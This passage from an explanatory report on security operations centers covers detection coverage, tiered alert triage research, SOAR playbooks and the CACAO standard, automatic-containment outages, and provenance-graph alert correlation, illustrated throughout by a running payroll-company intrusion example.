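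*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes an attempt by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense to measure coverage better. The Center breaks each technique into implementations, which are distinct ways to carry it out. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows with PowerShell or by editing the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. If a technique has eight known implementations and the SOC's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8, although an ordinary chart would show a green square. The Center's calculator also scores how hard the signals are to evade and how well they separate attacks from normal activity. The results are more informative than a color, but the calculator works only from the text of the rules and a table of standard scores. It doesn't test the rules on a live network, and it can't count implementations that nobody has described.

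MITRE also runs product evaluations, in which its staff imitate a known group's attack against security products and record what each product detects. Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, and 12 of the advertisements promoted results from these evaluations. In its guidelines, MITRE tells readers to study the details of each detection, but the advertisements gave headline figures such as coverage. NetSPI, a security testing company, calls the evaluations a small-scale demonstration. They can show that a product can detect a step, but not whether it would do so at the payroll company, where an engineer has made an exception for the clerks' accounts.

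One way to measure how well a SOC detects and reports attacks is to stage them. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) used ATT&CK to assemble artificial attacks from recorded network traffic and injected them into the monitoring system of a university department. They asked 124 students to act as analysts, some using a well-configured system and others a poorly configured one, and compared the students' reports with the injected attacks. The method detected the difference between the two configurations. The students' scores are weak evidence of how professional analysts would perform, but the same procedure would work in a commercial SOC, and it tests the detection rules and the analysts together.

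### Techniques that administrators also use

In *Detection Engineering*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines an ambiguous technique as one whose observable data are not enough to determine intent. Valid Accounts, from the payroll table, is a clear example because employees use valid accounts every day.

*SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much trouble this causes for detectors that read Windows commands. It took 50 commands from published reports on Volt Typhoon, which relied on tools built into Windows, and matched them with 50 harmless commands that used the same tools. A detector built on the language model BERT had scored 99% accuracy on ordinary validation data but caught only 58% of the Volt Typhoon commands. The 99% score meant little because harmless commands outnumbered malicious ones 15 to 1 in the validation data, so a detector that never raised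 an alert would have scored about 94%.

The researchers' own system, SENTINEL, caught 94% of the malicious commands. It also flagged 10% of the harmless ones, a hundred times the false-positive rate in the earlier worked example, though these were unusually difficult cases. Part of SENTINEL analyzes up to five commands from the same hour, since a series of harmless-looking commands can add up to an attack. Without that part, accuracy on the 100 commands fell by only two percentage points. A one-hour window also would not connect the payroll attacker's theft of the password on Tuesday with its use on Thursday.

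The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) replies that defenders can often resolve the ambiguity with context, including the other steps in the chain. It has also worked out the minimum telemetry needed to detect such techniques. For the Thursday login, the most useful context would be the program that read the clerk's saved passwords two days earlier and the large transfer that followed, neither of which is available to a rule that uses only login records.

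## Triage by tiers of human analysts

The SOC's records often contain the context that would explain an ambiguous login, but someone has to look for it. Many SOCs divide analysts into tiers and give this job to the least experienced, in tier 1. These analysts pass only the alerts they can't dismiss to more skilled analysts in tier 2 and, if necessary, tier 3.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, a study based on interviews with 18 analysts and managers, describe a typical hierarchy. In outline, it works like this:

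| Tier | Receives | Decides | Passes on | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New alerts | Whether an alert could be an attack | A ticket with the alert and supporting evidence | Close or escalate the alert |
| 2 | Tickets from tier 1 | Which systems the attack affects and how far it has spread | Cases that need rarer skills | Block activity, disable an account, or keep watching for more evidence |
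| 3 | Cases from tier 2 | What happened in the hardest cases | Findings and advice for management | Varies with the organization's incident response policy |

In large organizations, tier 3 analysts may also search for undetected intruders and test the organization's defenses. Analysts in lower tiers have less time for each case. Some SOCs have no tiers.

Tiers reserve senior analysts' scarce time for alerts that a quick check can't settle. If a SOC receives 300 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the initial checks take 50 hours. If tier 1 escalates one alert in 20, tier 2 gets 15 cases, which at an hour each keep about two senior analysts busy for a day. Without tier 1, the senior analysts would also have to do the 50 hours of initial checks. Tiering saves them less time if tier 1 escalates too many alerts or if tier 2 has to collect the same evidence again.

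### The payroll alert moves up

Suppose the engineer never made an exception for the payroll clerks' accounts, so the Thursday login at 9 p.m. raises an alert. A tier 1 analyst sees that the account has permission to use the server and that the login came from the clerk's usual computer. But it is the middle of the month, when payroll staff rarely work late. The analyst escalates the alert with a short ticket: "Late login to payroll server, valid password, usual computer, not month-end."

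The ticket records the facts that made the analyst suspicious. It omits the searches that found nothing, so tier 2 can't tell them from searches the analyst had no time to run. It also has no link to an alert from Tuesday, when the EDR software detected an unfamiliar program reading saved passwords on the same computer. A colleague took the program for a password manager and closed that alert.

The tier 2 analyst finds the program and the attacker's remote connection in the computer's EDR records, then phones the clerk, who has been at home since six. The clerk mentions that Tuesday's email asked about a particular employee's payslip. The analyst disables the account, cuts the computer off from the network, and sends tier 3 a timeline, the names of the affected machines and the addresses the attacker used. In the ticket, the analyst describes the email only as "phishing, payroll theme". That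 is enough to look for the same malware elsewhere, but it leaves out the employee's name, which was the only sign that the attacker might be targeting one person.

Tier 3 checks other computers for the program and reports to the managers, who must decide whether to halt the next payroll run. The summary the managers receive describes the damage and the recommended action but omits most of the evidence, so they can't easily judge how well the evidence supports any theory of the attacker's aim.

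Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) point out in *'Give Me Structure'* that analysts may include different evidence when they escalate an alert. According to *SOC Tiers Explained*, a guide by the security vendor Intezer, tier 2 often collects evidence that tier 1 has already collected, and tier 1 rarely learns what happened to the alerts it escalated.

### Closed alerts are hard to recover

Tier 1 analysts are the least experienced, but they make the decision that is hardest to reverse, which is to close an alert. An unnecessary escalation wastes some of tier 2's time, but tier 2 can correct it. The record of a wrongly closed alert stays in the SIEM, but an analyst will probably return to it only if a later alert or a search for intruders leads there.

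Senior analysts could recheck a sample of closed alerts, but this works better for estimating the error rate than for catching a particular mistake. If tier 1 closes 285 alerts in a day and one was an attack, rechecking 28 gives about a 10% chance of finding it.

### How accurately junior analysts judge alerts

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues tested ten new tier 1 analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven. The SOC recruits them as interns from a university security program, and they stay for only four to six months. The researchers took 178 alerts from a customer's network and created another 22 by replaying recorded attacks. Each analyst judged 80 of the 200 alerts. A senior analyst supplied the correct answers for 50, including all 22 attack alerts.

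Five of the analysts worked as usual. The other five followed a four-stage process in which they checked whether the alert was relevant to the customer, looked for related alerts, examined the affected computer's activity, and assessed the evidence that an attack had taken place and succeeded.

| Alerts judged correctly | Usual method | Four-stage process |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 29 of 44 (66%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
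| Other alerts | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All scored alerts | 82 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

The process made a difference only for the attack alerts, which the analysts also found harder. Each staged attack produced one to four alerts, so an analyst who dismissed one alert did not always miss the attack.

Analysts who worked as usual often dismissed an alert because of a single fact. One rejected an alert about traffic to a botnet's control server because the connection contained only 10 packets and the analyst believed anything under 50 was harmless. The researchers later learned that this threshold came from a different attack, password guessing over the remote login protocol SSH. Two others dismissed an alert partly because rules of that type had produced many false positives before. Analysts who followed the process escalated that alert after noticing its connection to another suspicious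 one.

The experiment was small, and the researchers did not assign the analysts at random. The first five recruits received the process and extra training in it, and the next five did not, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. All the staged attacks also involved malware, and an intruder with a valid password, as in the payroll case, could be harder to recognize.

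The process specifies what information to collect but leaves the verdict to the analyst. Tier 1 work becomes a little more clearly defined but still requires judgment. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues warn against reducing it to a set of automatic answers, because attacks change and mechanical work may contribute to burnout.

In 2025, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* looked more closely at how analysts at the same SOC reach a verdict. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues asked five junior analysts to think aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts considered the context around the affected computer in 97% of investigations but related or earlier alerts in only 48%. They often relied on memory for an alert's history, and the researchers saw an analyst look it up only once.

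The SOC also instructs tier 1 to escalate alerts one at a time, even when several belong to the same attack. Analysts remarked only once that an alert was part of an attack they had already investigated. Someone in a higher tier therefore has to connect the related alerts, and any that tier 1 has closed will be missing.

The researchers then built a tool that displays the four stages beside an alert and prepares some of the searches. Four other junior analysts used it in 36 investigations and considered related or earlier alerts in 89% of them. They needed a median of 5.5 actions for an attack alert, compared with 8 in the first study. These results describe how the analysts worked and do not show that their verdicts became more accurate.

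### Correct verdicts, weak explanations

Tier 2 analysts need to know why tier 1 considers an alert suspicious. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested whether analysts can explain this. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from its own recent alerts. The analysts had their normal tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat and write down their reasons.

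The analysts judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly, or 83%, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. All of them recognized a scheduled scan by the company's own vulnerability scanner, and eight explained it properly. In another case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed traffic from the company's developers, but only one could explain why it had raised an alert. Some explanations merely repeated the name of the alert.

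The 83% accuracy is less impressive given that four of the six cases were false positives, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. The paper also lists one case as a false positive in a table but describes it as a true alarm in a footnote. If the footnote is right, accuracy falls to 75%.

Participants' experience and confidence were poor predictors of the quality of their explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations. Participants often complained of missing information, but almost everything they wanted was in the logs or in the database of the company's equipment. The best performers compared several log fields with that database and looked for related activity.

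The test conditions may account for some of the weak explanations, since the analysts had about five minutes per case and could not talk to colleagues. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. At a real handover, though, tier 2 would have the same trouble with a badly written explanation.

### The effect of false alarms on analysts

Tier 1 analysts spend most of their time on benign alerts, which could make them worse at recognizing real ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this with 52 volunteers, mostly students, at an American university. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that were accessed from two distant cities in too short a time for someone to travel between them. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were.

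Both groups escalated a similar share of the real alarms, with medians of 83% and 86%. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its median precision (the share of escalated alarms that were real) was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the other group.

Most of the difference in precision comes from the base-rate effect and does not show that judgment got worse. Judging by its medians, the first group escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had judged equally well, its precision would still have been only about 0.39, because it saw 43 false alarms and 7 real ones. In fact, both groups got about three-quarters of their decisions right. The extra false escalations would still take up tier 2 analysts' time.

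Real SOCs can have an even higher share of false alarms, and an hour in a computer lab can't reproduce months of shift work. The paper cites a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people did become worse at spotting attacks, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

### Disagreements between managers and analysts

Kokulu and colleagues found that managers and analysts often disagreed about what was wrong with their SOC.

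| Problem | Analysts who reported it | Managers who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Ineffective performance metrics | 50% | 10% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |

With only eight analysts and ten managers, one person's answer can shift these percentages by ten points or more. The disagreement over metrics still matters for triage because common measures, such as tickets per analyst and average time to close an incident, count wrongly closed alerts the same way as correctly closed ones. The number of incidents handled is still the most commonly reported SOC metric, according to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), an annual survey by the security training organization SANS.

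One analyst dismissed automation as a buzzword that managers valued more than the work itself. Managers and analysts agreed more about false positives, which 15 of the 18 interviewees did not consider a major problem.

### SOCs without tiers

Some practitioners want to abolish tiers. Forrester's *Tear Down The Tiered Analyst System In The SOC* proposes that every analyst should handle alerts from start to finish. In the payroll case, the analyst who phoned the clerk would also write the report for management and could mention the employee named in the email. Analysts would see how their cases ended and could learn from their mistakes. MSSP Alert's *Going Tierless: The Benefits of a Flat SOC* argues that removing tiers improves the service and helps the SOC keep its staff. An analyst interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues also wanted to phase out tiers because they limit what each analyst can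 see.

The main objection to a SOC without tiers is the cost of skilled staff. Kokulu and colleagues note that such a SOC expects everyone to have similar skills, so that each person can handle an incident alone. In the earlier example, the 50 hours of routine checking would fall to people who can also run a full investigation. MSSP Alert concedes that tiers may be more efficient at scale. Even without tiers, a case that outlasts a shift needs a handover.

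Removing tiers does not make it easier to reverse the decision to close an alert wrongly. A more skilled analyst may close fewer attacks by mistake, but there may still be nobody checking those decisions. An analyst who handles a case alone could also settle on the wrong explanation early and interpret later evidence to fit it, whereas a second analyst might question it.

The hierarchy can also come back informally. In an episode of the podcast SuperSOC, Rob van Os, a specialist in assessing SOCs, discusses organizing analysts by skill and the danger of "shadow tiering".

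Forrester reports that the approach has worked at large enterprises and security vendors. Such organizations may hire skilled analysts more easily than others, so their success is limited evidence that it would work elsewhere. A better test would run the same simulated attacks against tiered and tierless SOCs with equal budgets and compare what each finds.

### Staffing and the effect of AI on tier 1

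Skilled staff remain hard to find. SANS (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners and 69 senior security executives. Practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their biggest challenge, though only 14% did so. Among the executives, 59% said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Meaningful work and career progression were the main reasons people stayed, and pay came fourth. The tier system fits poorly with these priorities because it gives the newest analysts the most repetitive work. Some organizations pay an outside company to do the first round of triage.

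AI has begun to take over some of this work. Crowley reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Most of the others use them individually, without consistent checks on the results. Crowley warns that this can produce confident, polished answers that nobody on the team has the expertise to challenge.

Many alerts never reach even a tier 1 analyst. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts received no investigation and only 2% of organizations fully investigated every alert. In the same survey, 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. Dropzone sells AI for this purpose, so it has an interest in showing that human analysts can't keep up.

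The automation vendor Swimlane surveyed 500 security workers in the US and the UK in August and September 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*). Most found their work more satisfying with AI, including those who thought it was holding back their skills, and many expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get (Zorz, 2026, *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*). AI is also creating opportunities to learn more strategic skills, according to *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026). Analysts have traditionally learned to recognize ordinary activity in Tier 1, so a SOC that automates that tier will need another way to train the people who take its escalations.

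## Automated playbooks for enrichment and response

Tier 1 analysts spend much of their time looking things up, such as who owns a computer or who else received an email. Software can do a lot of this by running a playbook, and SOAR platforms run playbooks across many security tools. The research firm Gartner coined the term "SOAR" in 2017, according to *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022). Unlike a SIEM, a SOAR platform also carries out steps of the investigation and response.

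### How a playbook runs

A trigger, such as a particular type of alert or an email that an employee reports, starts the playbook. The software then makes enrichment calls, which are requests to other tools for context. Branch conditions compare the answers with values set by an engineer to determine which actions follow. Actions make changes, such as blocking an address or isolating a computer. At an approval gate, the software pauses until an authorized person agrees. At the end, it records what it did and either closes the case or passes it to an analyst.

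Enrichment is the safest part to automate because most lookups change nothing. The staff directory shows who owns an account, and the equipment inventory shows what a computer is for. VirusTotal, a website that combines the verdicts of many antivirus products, gives a score for a file. The SIEM lists earlier alerts about the same machine, which junior analysts often overlook. A playbook can attach those earlier alerts to every new one, though somebody still has to judge what they mean.

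### A phishing playbook for the payroll company

Suppose a second payroll clerk receives Tuesday's email about a payslip and reports it as suspicious. The company's playbook might look like this:

| Step | What the software does | Reversible? | Needs a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a case and copies in the sender, links and attachment | Yes | No |
| 2 | Looks up the sender, links and file in threat intelligence, and runs the attachment in the company's sandbox | Changes nothing | No |
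| 3 | Branch: goes to step 4 if any result is malicious, or to step 10 if all are clean. Sends anything else to an analyst | Changes nothing | Only if a result is missing or unclear |
| 4 | Searches for other recipients and for computers that ran the attachment | Changes nothing | No |
| 5 | Moves every copy of the email to quarantine | Yes | No |
| 6 | Branch: goes to step 7 if a computer ran the attachment, otherwise to step 10 | Changes nothing | No |
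| 7 | Isolates each computer that ran it | Yes, but the user loses working time | Only for servers and other critical machines |
| 8 | Disables the user's account and ends its open sessions | Yes, but the user may lose unsaved work | Yes |
| 9 | Erases the computer and reinstalls its software | No | Yes, after an analyst has saved the evidence |
| 10 | Tells the person who reported the email and closes the case | Yes | Only if steps 7 to 9 ran |

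In the payroll case, the software finds that the first clerk opened the attachment, and it isolates that clerk's computer. It then prompts an analyst to approve step 8. This step matters because the malware has already sent the clerk's password to the attacker, who might be able to use it from another machine. If the analyst approves in time, the attacker can't use that account on Thursday.

The engineer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. Erasing a computer can wait until morning, but the company might want the software to isolate a critical machine after ten minutes without an answer. The playbook has no step for working out why the email's sender asked about one particular employee.

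### The CACAO standard

Companies often keep playbooks in documents, spreadsheets or their own formats, which makes the playbooks hard to share or run automatically, according to *From Legacy to Standard* (2025). *Towards Incident Response Orchestration and Automation for the Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2024) explains that commercial products mostly use proprietary formats tied to the vendor's system. The standards organization OASIS developed a common format called CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations. The current version, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, dates from November 2023.

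A CACAO playbook is a structured text file that software can read. It has eight types of step: start, end, action, conditional, loop, parallel, switch (a choice among several branches), and a call to another playbook. Each command has an agent that carries it out and a target that it acts on. In simplified form, step 7 could look like this:

```
Type:      action
Agent:     the EDR system
Command:   isolate from the network
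Target:    the clerk's computer
Next:      step 8
```

OASIS also distinguishes mitigation playbooks, which limit the damage for now, from remediation playbooks, which fix the problem. Isolating the clerk's computer is mitigation, and the company should reverse it after remediation. Only a playbook's creator may issue new versions under the same identifier. The creator can also revoke a playbook that is no longer valid.

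OASIS expects most playbooks shared in a common format to need changes before another organization can run them, because organizations use different tools and systems. For example, a hospital that copied the payroll company's playbook would still have to write its own list of critical machines.

### Every branch is fixed in advance

This kind of playbook is the clearest example of a bounded component in a SOC. It handles one type of report, gets its information from the listed lookups, and takes only the actions in the table. It stops when it closes the case or hands it over. A detection rule is just as bounded, but it can only raise an alert. The playbook can change several systems, yet an engineer can still list everything it might do. Apart from approvals, it has four paths: an unclear result, a clean email, a malicious email that nobody opened, and a malicious email that somebody did.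 The engineer can test all four before the company uses the playbook.

The limit on authority also depends on the software's credentials. If the SOAR platform uses an administrator account with full access to every system, a faulty or hijacked playbook could do much more than the table allows. Some tools let the organization set the limit separately for each group of machines. For example, according to AT&T Cybersecurity, a "Detect" policy in the EDR product SentinelOne only raises an alert, while a "Protect" policy also lets the software stop and quarantine a malicious program.

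An automated playbook applies judgments that people made when they wrote it. ASD's ACSC recommends involving security staff, platform engineers, developers, and legal or risk experts in deciding what to automate. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues note that tier 1 analysts at some SOCs do little more than execute steps that others have written.

### A test with Navy analysts

Bridges and colleagues ran the first hands-on user study of SOAR tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as part of a US Navy competition. They built a simulated network with a full set of SOC tools to test six commercial SOAR products. The 24 participants, 21 from four Navy SOCs, investigated staged incidents with and without SOAR. In one task, they retrieved a suspicious file, checked its VirusTotal score and decided whether it was benign, suspicious or malicious. This took about 15 minutes by hand and was almost instant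 with SOAR.

Four of the six tools clearly shortened investigations on average, and the other two did no worse than working without SOAR. But the tickets were less accurate and less complete with every tool. Some tools filled in a field automatically in one investigation and left it empty in another. Tier 2 analysts depend on these tickets, so collecting the missing details might take up some of the time that tier 1 saves.

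The participants tended to perform slightly worse with the tools they liked more. Before the test, they had named automation as the feature they wanted most. After using the tools, several worried that too much was automatic, and one wanted a person to review each ticket before it closed. The senior analysts preferred software that gathered the evidence and then prompted them for a decision.

The study probably understates what a well-maintained SOAR platform can do. Vendors had only 13 working days to prepare, seven of them in the test network, and many of the faults looked fixable. The study was also small, tested products from 2022, and involved mostly Navy staff.

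### How playbooks fail

A playbook can fail when an attack doesn't match any of its branches. Suppose an attacker hijacks the email account of the payroll company's accountant and asks for next month's payment to go to a new bank account. The email comes from a familiar sender and has no link or attachment, so the checks in step 2 find nothing suspicious and the software closes the case.

Changes in other tools can have the same effect. For example, if a threat intelligence service renames its "verdict" field to "result", the playbook may receive an empty value. A branch that treats everything except "malicious" as clean would then close every case. Step 3 avoids this by sending missing results to an analyst, but only if the engineer thought to include that rule. The SOAR vendor D3 Security criticizes competitors for relying on connections maintained by customers or volunteers, because these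 break and users have to repair them.

In a more drastic test, Bridges and colleagues cut the internet connection and then started a malware investigation. Only one of the six tools completed its playbook and warned about the failed lookups. Three stalled, one of them without an error message, and a cloud-based tool could not start. The sixth finished but gave a wrong result, the most dangerous outcome because an analyst would have no obvious reason to check it.

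Missing or outdated context can lead to the wrong action even if all the tools work. If the inventory still lists a new payroll server as an ordinary workstation, step 7 will isolate it without human approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists detection without this kind of context first among gaps in incident response. CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025) tells responders to determine a machine's function and its user's role before isolating it. By contrast, the security company Red Canary gives an example of a trigger that automatically isolates servers and workstations after any high-severity detection.

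Attackers can also stay below a threshold. If a playbook treats a file as malicious only when at least five antivirus products flag it, an attacker can write new malware that no product recognizes yet. A rule that responds only when ten employees receive the same email misses an attack on a single payroll clerk. Lowering the thresholds would catch more of these attacks, but the software would also act on more harmless files and emails.

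### When automatic containment causes an outage

On February 2, 2026, a third-party reputation feed classified a harmless file as malicious. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) reports that this enrichment error caused false alerts in several regions. Some customers had allowed the product to enforce its verdicts, so it cut their computers off from the network. Pingoru's *SentinelOne incident* (2026), a page from an outage-tracking service, lists affected systems in the US, Canada and Germany and a duration of 3 hours and 49 minutes.

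Undoing such an action can take much longer than performing it, because someone first needs enough evidence to decide that undoing it is safe. Mechdyne, an IT services company, describes a false alarm that began one New Year's Day, when Microsoft's antivirus software started flagging a legitimate file from the software maker N-able. SentinelOne then quarantined the file on machines that Mechdyne managed and blocked their network traffic. Mechdyne could have reconnected the machines, but it couldn't rule out that an attacker had tampered with N-able's software, so it kept them offline until N-able confirmed that the file was legitimate.

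Identity systems can fail in a similar way. In April 2025, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some of the refresh tokens that keep users signed in. When it invalidated the tokens as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes Microsoft's explanation and describes how the alert locked the writer out of their account. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, administrators at various organizations reported mass lockouts.

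Requiring a person to act does not prevent all such mistakes. In February 2025, an employee at the internet services company Cloudflare accidentally disabled its whole storage service while responding to a report of a phishing site hosted there. The service was unavailable for 59 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) blamed human error and insufficient safeguards. An approval gate is therefore more useful if it shows what the action will affect, such as "1 website" or "all customers".

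### When to isolate a computer

Fast containment can stop an attack before it spreads. Microsoft describes how its software isolated a computer at the direct-selling company QNET 128 seconds after the first alert. The software took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and select a response, and another 26 to isolate the computer. It selected isolation because it found malicious code on one machine and no sign that the attacker had moved to others. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity.

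The vendor selected this success, and the attacker apparently controlled only one computer. If an intruder controls several, isolating one can be a mistake. Suppose the payroll attacker has also installed a backdoor on the file server. When the clerk's computer goes offline, the attacker sees the connection drop and may use the server to delete logs, copy the remaining files or install malware that the SOC hasn't seen. The company might do better to search quietly for the other compromised machines and isolate them all at once.

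Waiting has a cost too, because the attacker can continue stealing data during the search. A rough comparison uses three quantities:

- p is the probability that the intruder controls other machines.
- A is the extra damage the intruder would do from those machines after noticing the isolation.
- W is the expected damage while the company searches before acting.

Isolating immediately is better if W is greater than p × A. If A is $500,000 and W is $100,000, the company should isolate immediately when p is 10%, because p × A is $50,000. At 60%, p × A is $300,000, so it should search first. This assumes the search will find the other machines without alerting the attacker.

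The phishing playbook has no estimate of p. An engineer could add a branch to count the computers that have contacted the attacker's server, but the count would miss a backdoor that uses a different address. To estimate p, someone has to combine evidence from across the network and consider what this attacker is likely to do.

CISA warns that automated actions may continue on an isolated machine if they don't need live contact with the attacker. For example, a program that is already encrypting the computer's files could carry on. Trellix's *Containment and remediation use case*, a product guide, cautions that immediate remediation may leave parts of the threat behind and complicate the situation.

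Microsoft limits the risk of automatic isolation in several ways. The feature isolates only workstations, ends the isolation after a set time, and lets staff release a machine early. Microsoft reports 99% precision, which would mean about one isolation in 100 is a mistake. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses or how often it isolates only one of several compromised machines.

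### The decline of SOAR as a separate product

Playbooks need constant maintenance. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues note that they are often out of date or too generic, so analysts may use them less than intended. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) cites research that found significant gaps in the design and usability of playbooks. One of the Navy analysts expected to spend a lot of time configuring and updating them. ASD's ACSC considers SOAR unsuitable for most organizations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced security team.

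By 2024, Gartner was skeptical of SOAR, a product category it had named. Its report *SOAR* (Schmidt, 2024) found that most organizations were not running dedicated automation tools, because of development problems, poor returns and unclear processes. Automating a whole workflow was also more likely to fail than automating single tasks. That year, Gartner's annual review of security technologies rated SOAR "obsolete before plateau", meaning that something else would replace it before it reached wide, stable use. *Is SOAR Obsolete?*, published by D3 Security, which sells SOAR software, reports this rating but argues that the underlying software worked and that the burden of writing playbooks was the problem. Torq, which sells a competing product, presents a similar Gartner assessment as the end of older SOAR products in *Gartner Says "SOAR Is Obsolete" in ITSM Hype Cycle*.

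Larger companies have bought most of the original SOAR vendors. The investment firm Activant Capital names Swimlane as the only exception, though D3 has also described itself as independent. SOAR functions increasingly come as part of a larger platform. Dropzone AI, summarizing Gartner's 2026 review, describes platforms that combine detection, investigation and response from a single vendor, such as Palo Alto Networks' XSIAM. Such platforms could leave customers with fewer connections to maintain. But ASD's ACSC warns that heavy reliance on one vendor can create a single point of failure and make it harder to monitor other companies' products.

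Vendors also offer AI agents that choose their own investigative steps, which reduces the need to write a branch for every case. D3 Security argues that an agent that only recommends a response does not replace SOAR, because the customer still needs software to carry it out. In Microsoft's product, AI analyzes the alerts and selects a response, and a fixed playbook called IsolateDevice then disconnects the computer.

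## Linking alerts into one attack with provenance graphs

An attack that raises several alerts can end up as several separate tickets, because playbooks and tier 1 analysts usually handle alerts one at a time. Connecting such alerts is called correlation. The simplest form groups alerts that come from, for example, the same computer within the same hour.

A one-hour window is too short to connect the Tuesday and Thursday alerts in the payroll case. A one-week window would connect them, but it would also include every other alert about that computer. In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues (2005) proposed linking alerts by cause. Two alerts are linked if the activity behind one led to the activity behind the other, or if both have a common cause, however far apart they are in time.

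### Nodes, edges and time order

A provenance graph records what could have caused what. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each edge is a timestamped operation, pointing in the direction of influence. If Word reads a document and then starts another program, one edge goes from the document to Word and another from Word to that program. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs from logs that many organizations already collect, including process records and web server logs.

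Time order rules out some causes. If someone changes a document at 10:30, the change can't explain what Word did at 10:05. But an edge shows only possible influence. If a program reads ten files and then writes an eleventh, the graph connects all ten to the new file, even if the program used only one of them.

### Tracing the payroll theft backward and forward

BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen introduced in 2003, starts from a suspicious file or process and builds a graph of its possible causes. It reads the log from the newest event to the oldest. If an event could have affected something already in the graph, and happened early enough to matter, BackTracker adds the event's source and then looks for that source's own causes.

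Suppose an analyst starts from the copy of the payroll records on the clerk's computer. With full logs, the trace would run like this:

| Time of event | Event | What the trace adds |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 21:14 | The remote access program writes the copy | The remote access program |
| Thursday 21:13 | That program receives data from the file server | The server and the original payroll file |
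| Tuesday 10:05 | The small program starts the remote access program | The small program |
| Tuesday 10:04 | Word starts the small program | Word |
| Tuesday 10:03 | Word reads the attachment | The attachment |
| Tuesday 10:02 | The mail program saves the attachment | The mail program and the email |

A forward trace from the attachment finds everything the attachment could have affected, including the connection that carried the password to the attacker, the login to the file server and the upload to the storage service. It might also reveal a backdoor that raised no alert and that the SOC would have to remove.

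King and colleagues extended BackTracker to trace forward and across machines, by matching each packet one computer sends with the packet another receives. They tested it with an attack that passed through five of 12 computers. From one alert, the system found all five and narrowed 814,262 files, processes and other objects to 420. It relied on Snort, a network detector, to choose which packets to follow.

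Researchers also used causal links to filter alerts on two computers exposed to the internet. Snort raised 39 alerts in two days, and a second detector flagged every process with full administrator rights. Only one Snort alert had a causal link to a flagged process, and it came from a real attack. One of the other 38 also came from a real attack, but the filter hid it because the intruder never gained administrator rights.

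This kind of tracing passes the four tests for a bounded component. Its task and its set of records are fixed, it can only draw a graph, and it stops when it runs out of connected events, but someone has to give it a starting point.

### Dependency explosion

The last step is harder than the table above suggests. The clerk's mail program may have received 120 messages by 10:02, and an ordinary log doesn't show which one contained the attachment. To avoid missing the right one, a trace has to include all 120, plus whatever led to each of them. This problem, called dependency explosion, affects any program that runs for a long time and handles many inputs.

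Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, staged a ransomware attack at the research company NEC Labs America. More than 100 alerts came in that day, and the graph for each had about 2,000 nodes on average. Researchers have tried several ways to shrink such graphs:

| Method | What it removes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore noisy files | Links through files that almost every session uses, such as the Linux list of logged-in users | Hides an attack that passes through one of these files |
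| Split a process into units of work | Inputs that belong to a different unit | Usually requires changes to the program's source code, which companies often can't make |
| Have the program report its current task | Every email except the one the user is reading | Requires a separate change to each program |
| Keep only rare paths | Activity that is common in the company | Can remove the true cause if it looks ordinary |

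King and colleagues used the third method to trace an email virus. They modified a mail server and a mail reader to record message numbers, which let them follow the virus back to the message that carried it. Hassan and colleagues' system, NoDoze, uses the fourth method. If a browser has connected to 50 common websites and one rare one before a malicious download, NoDoze keeps the rare one. An attacker could exploit this by putting the malware on a popular file-sharing site.

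### NoDoze: how rare is the path?

NoDoze also uses rarity to rank alerts. In the staged attack, a front-desk employee downloaded malware, which connected to other machines. The computer slowed down, so a technician ran a diagnostic tool, which also connected to another machine. Both connections raised alerts that looked much the same in isolation, but the events before and after them were very different.

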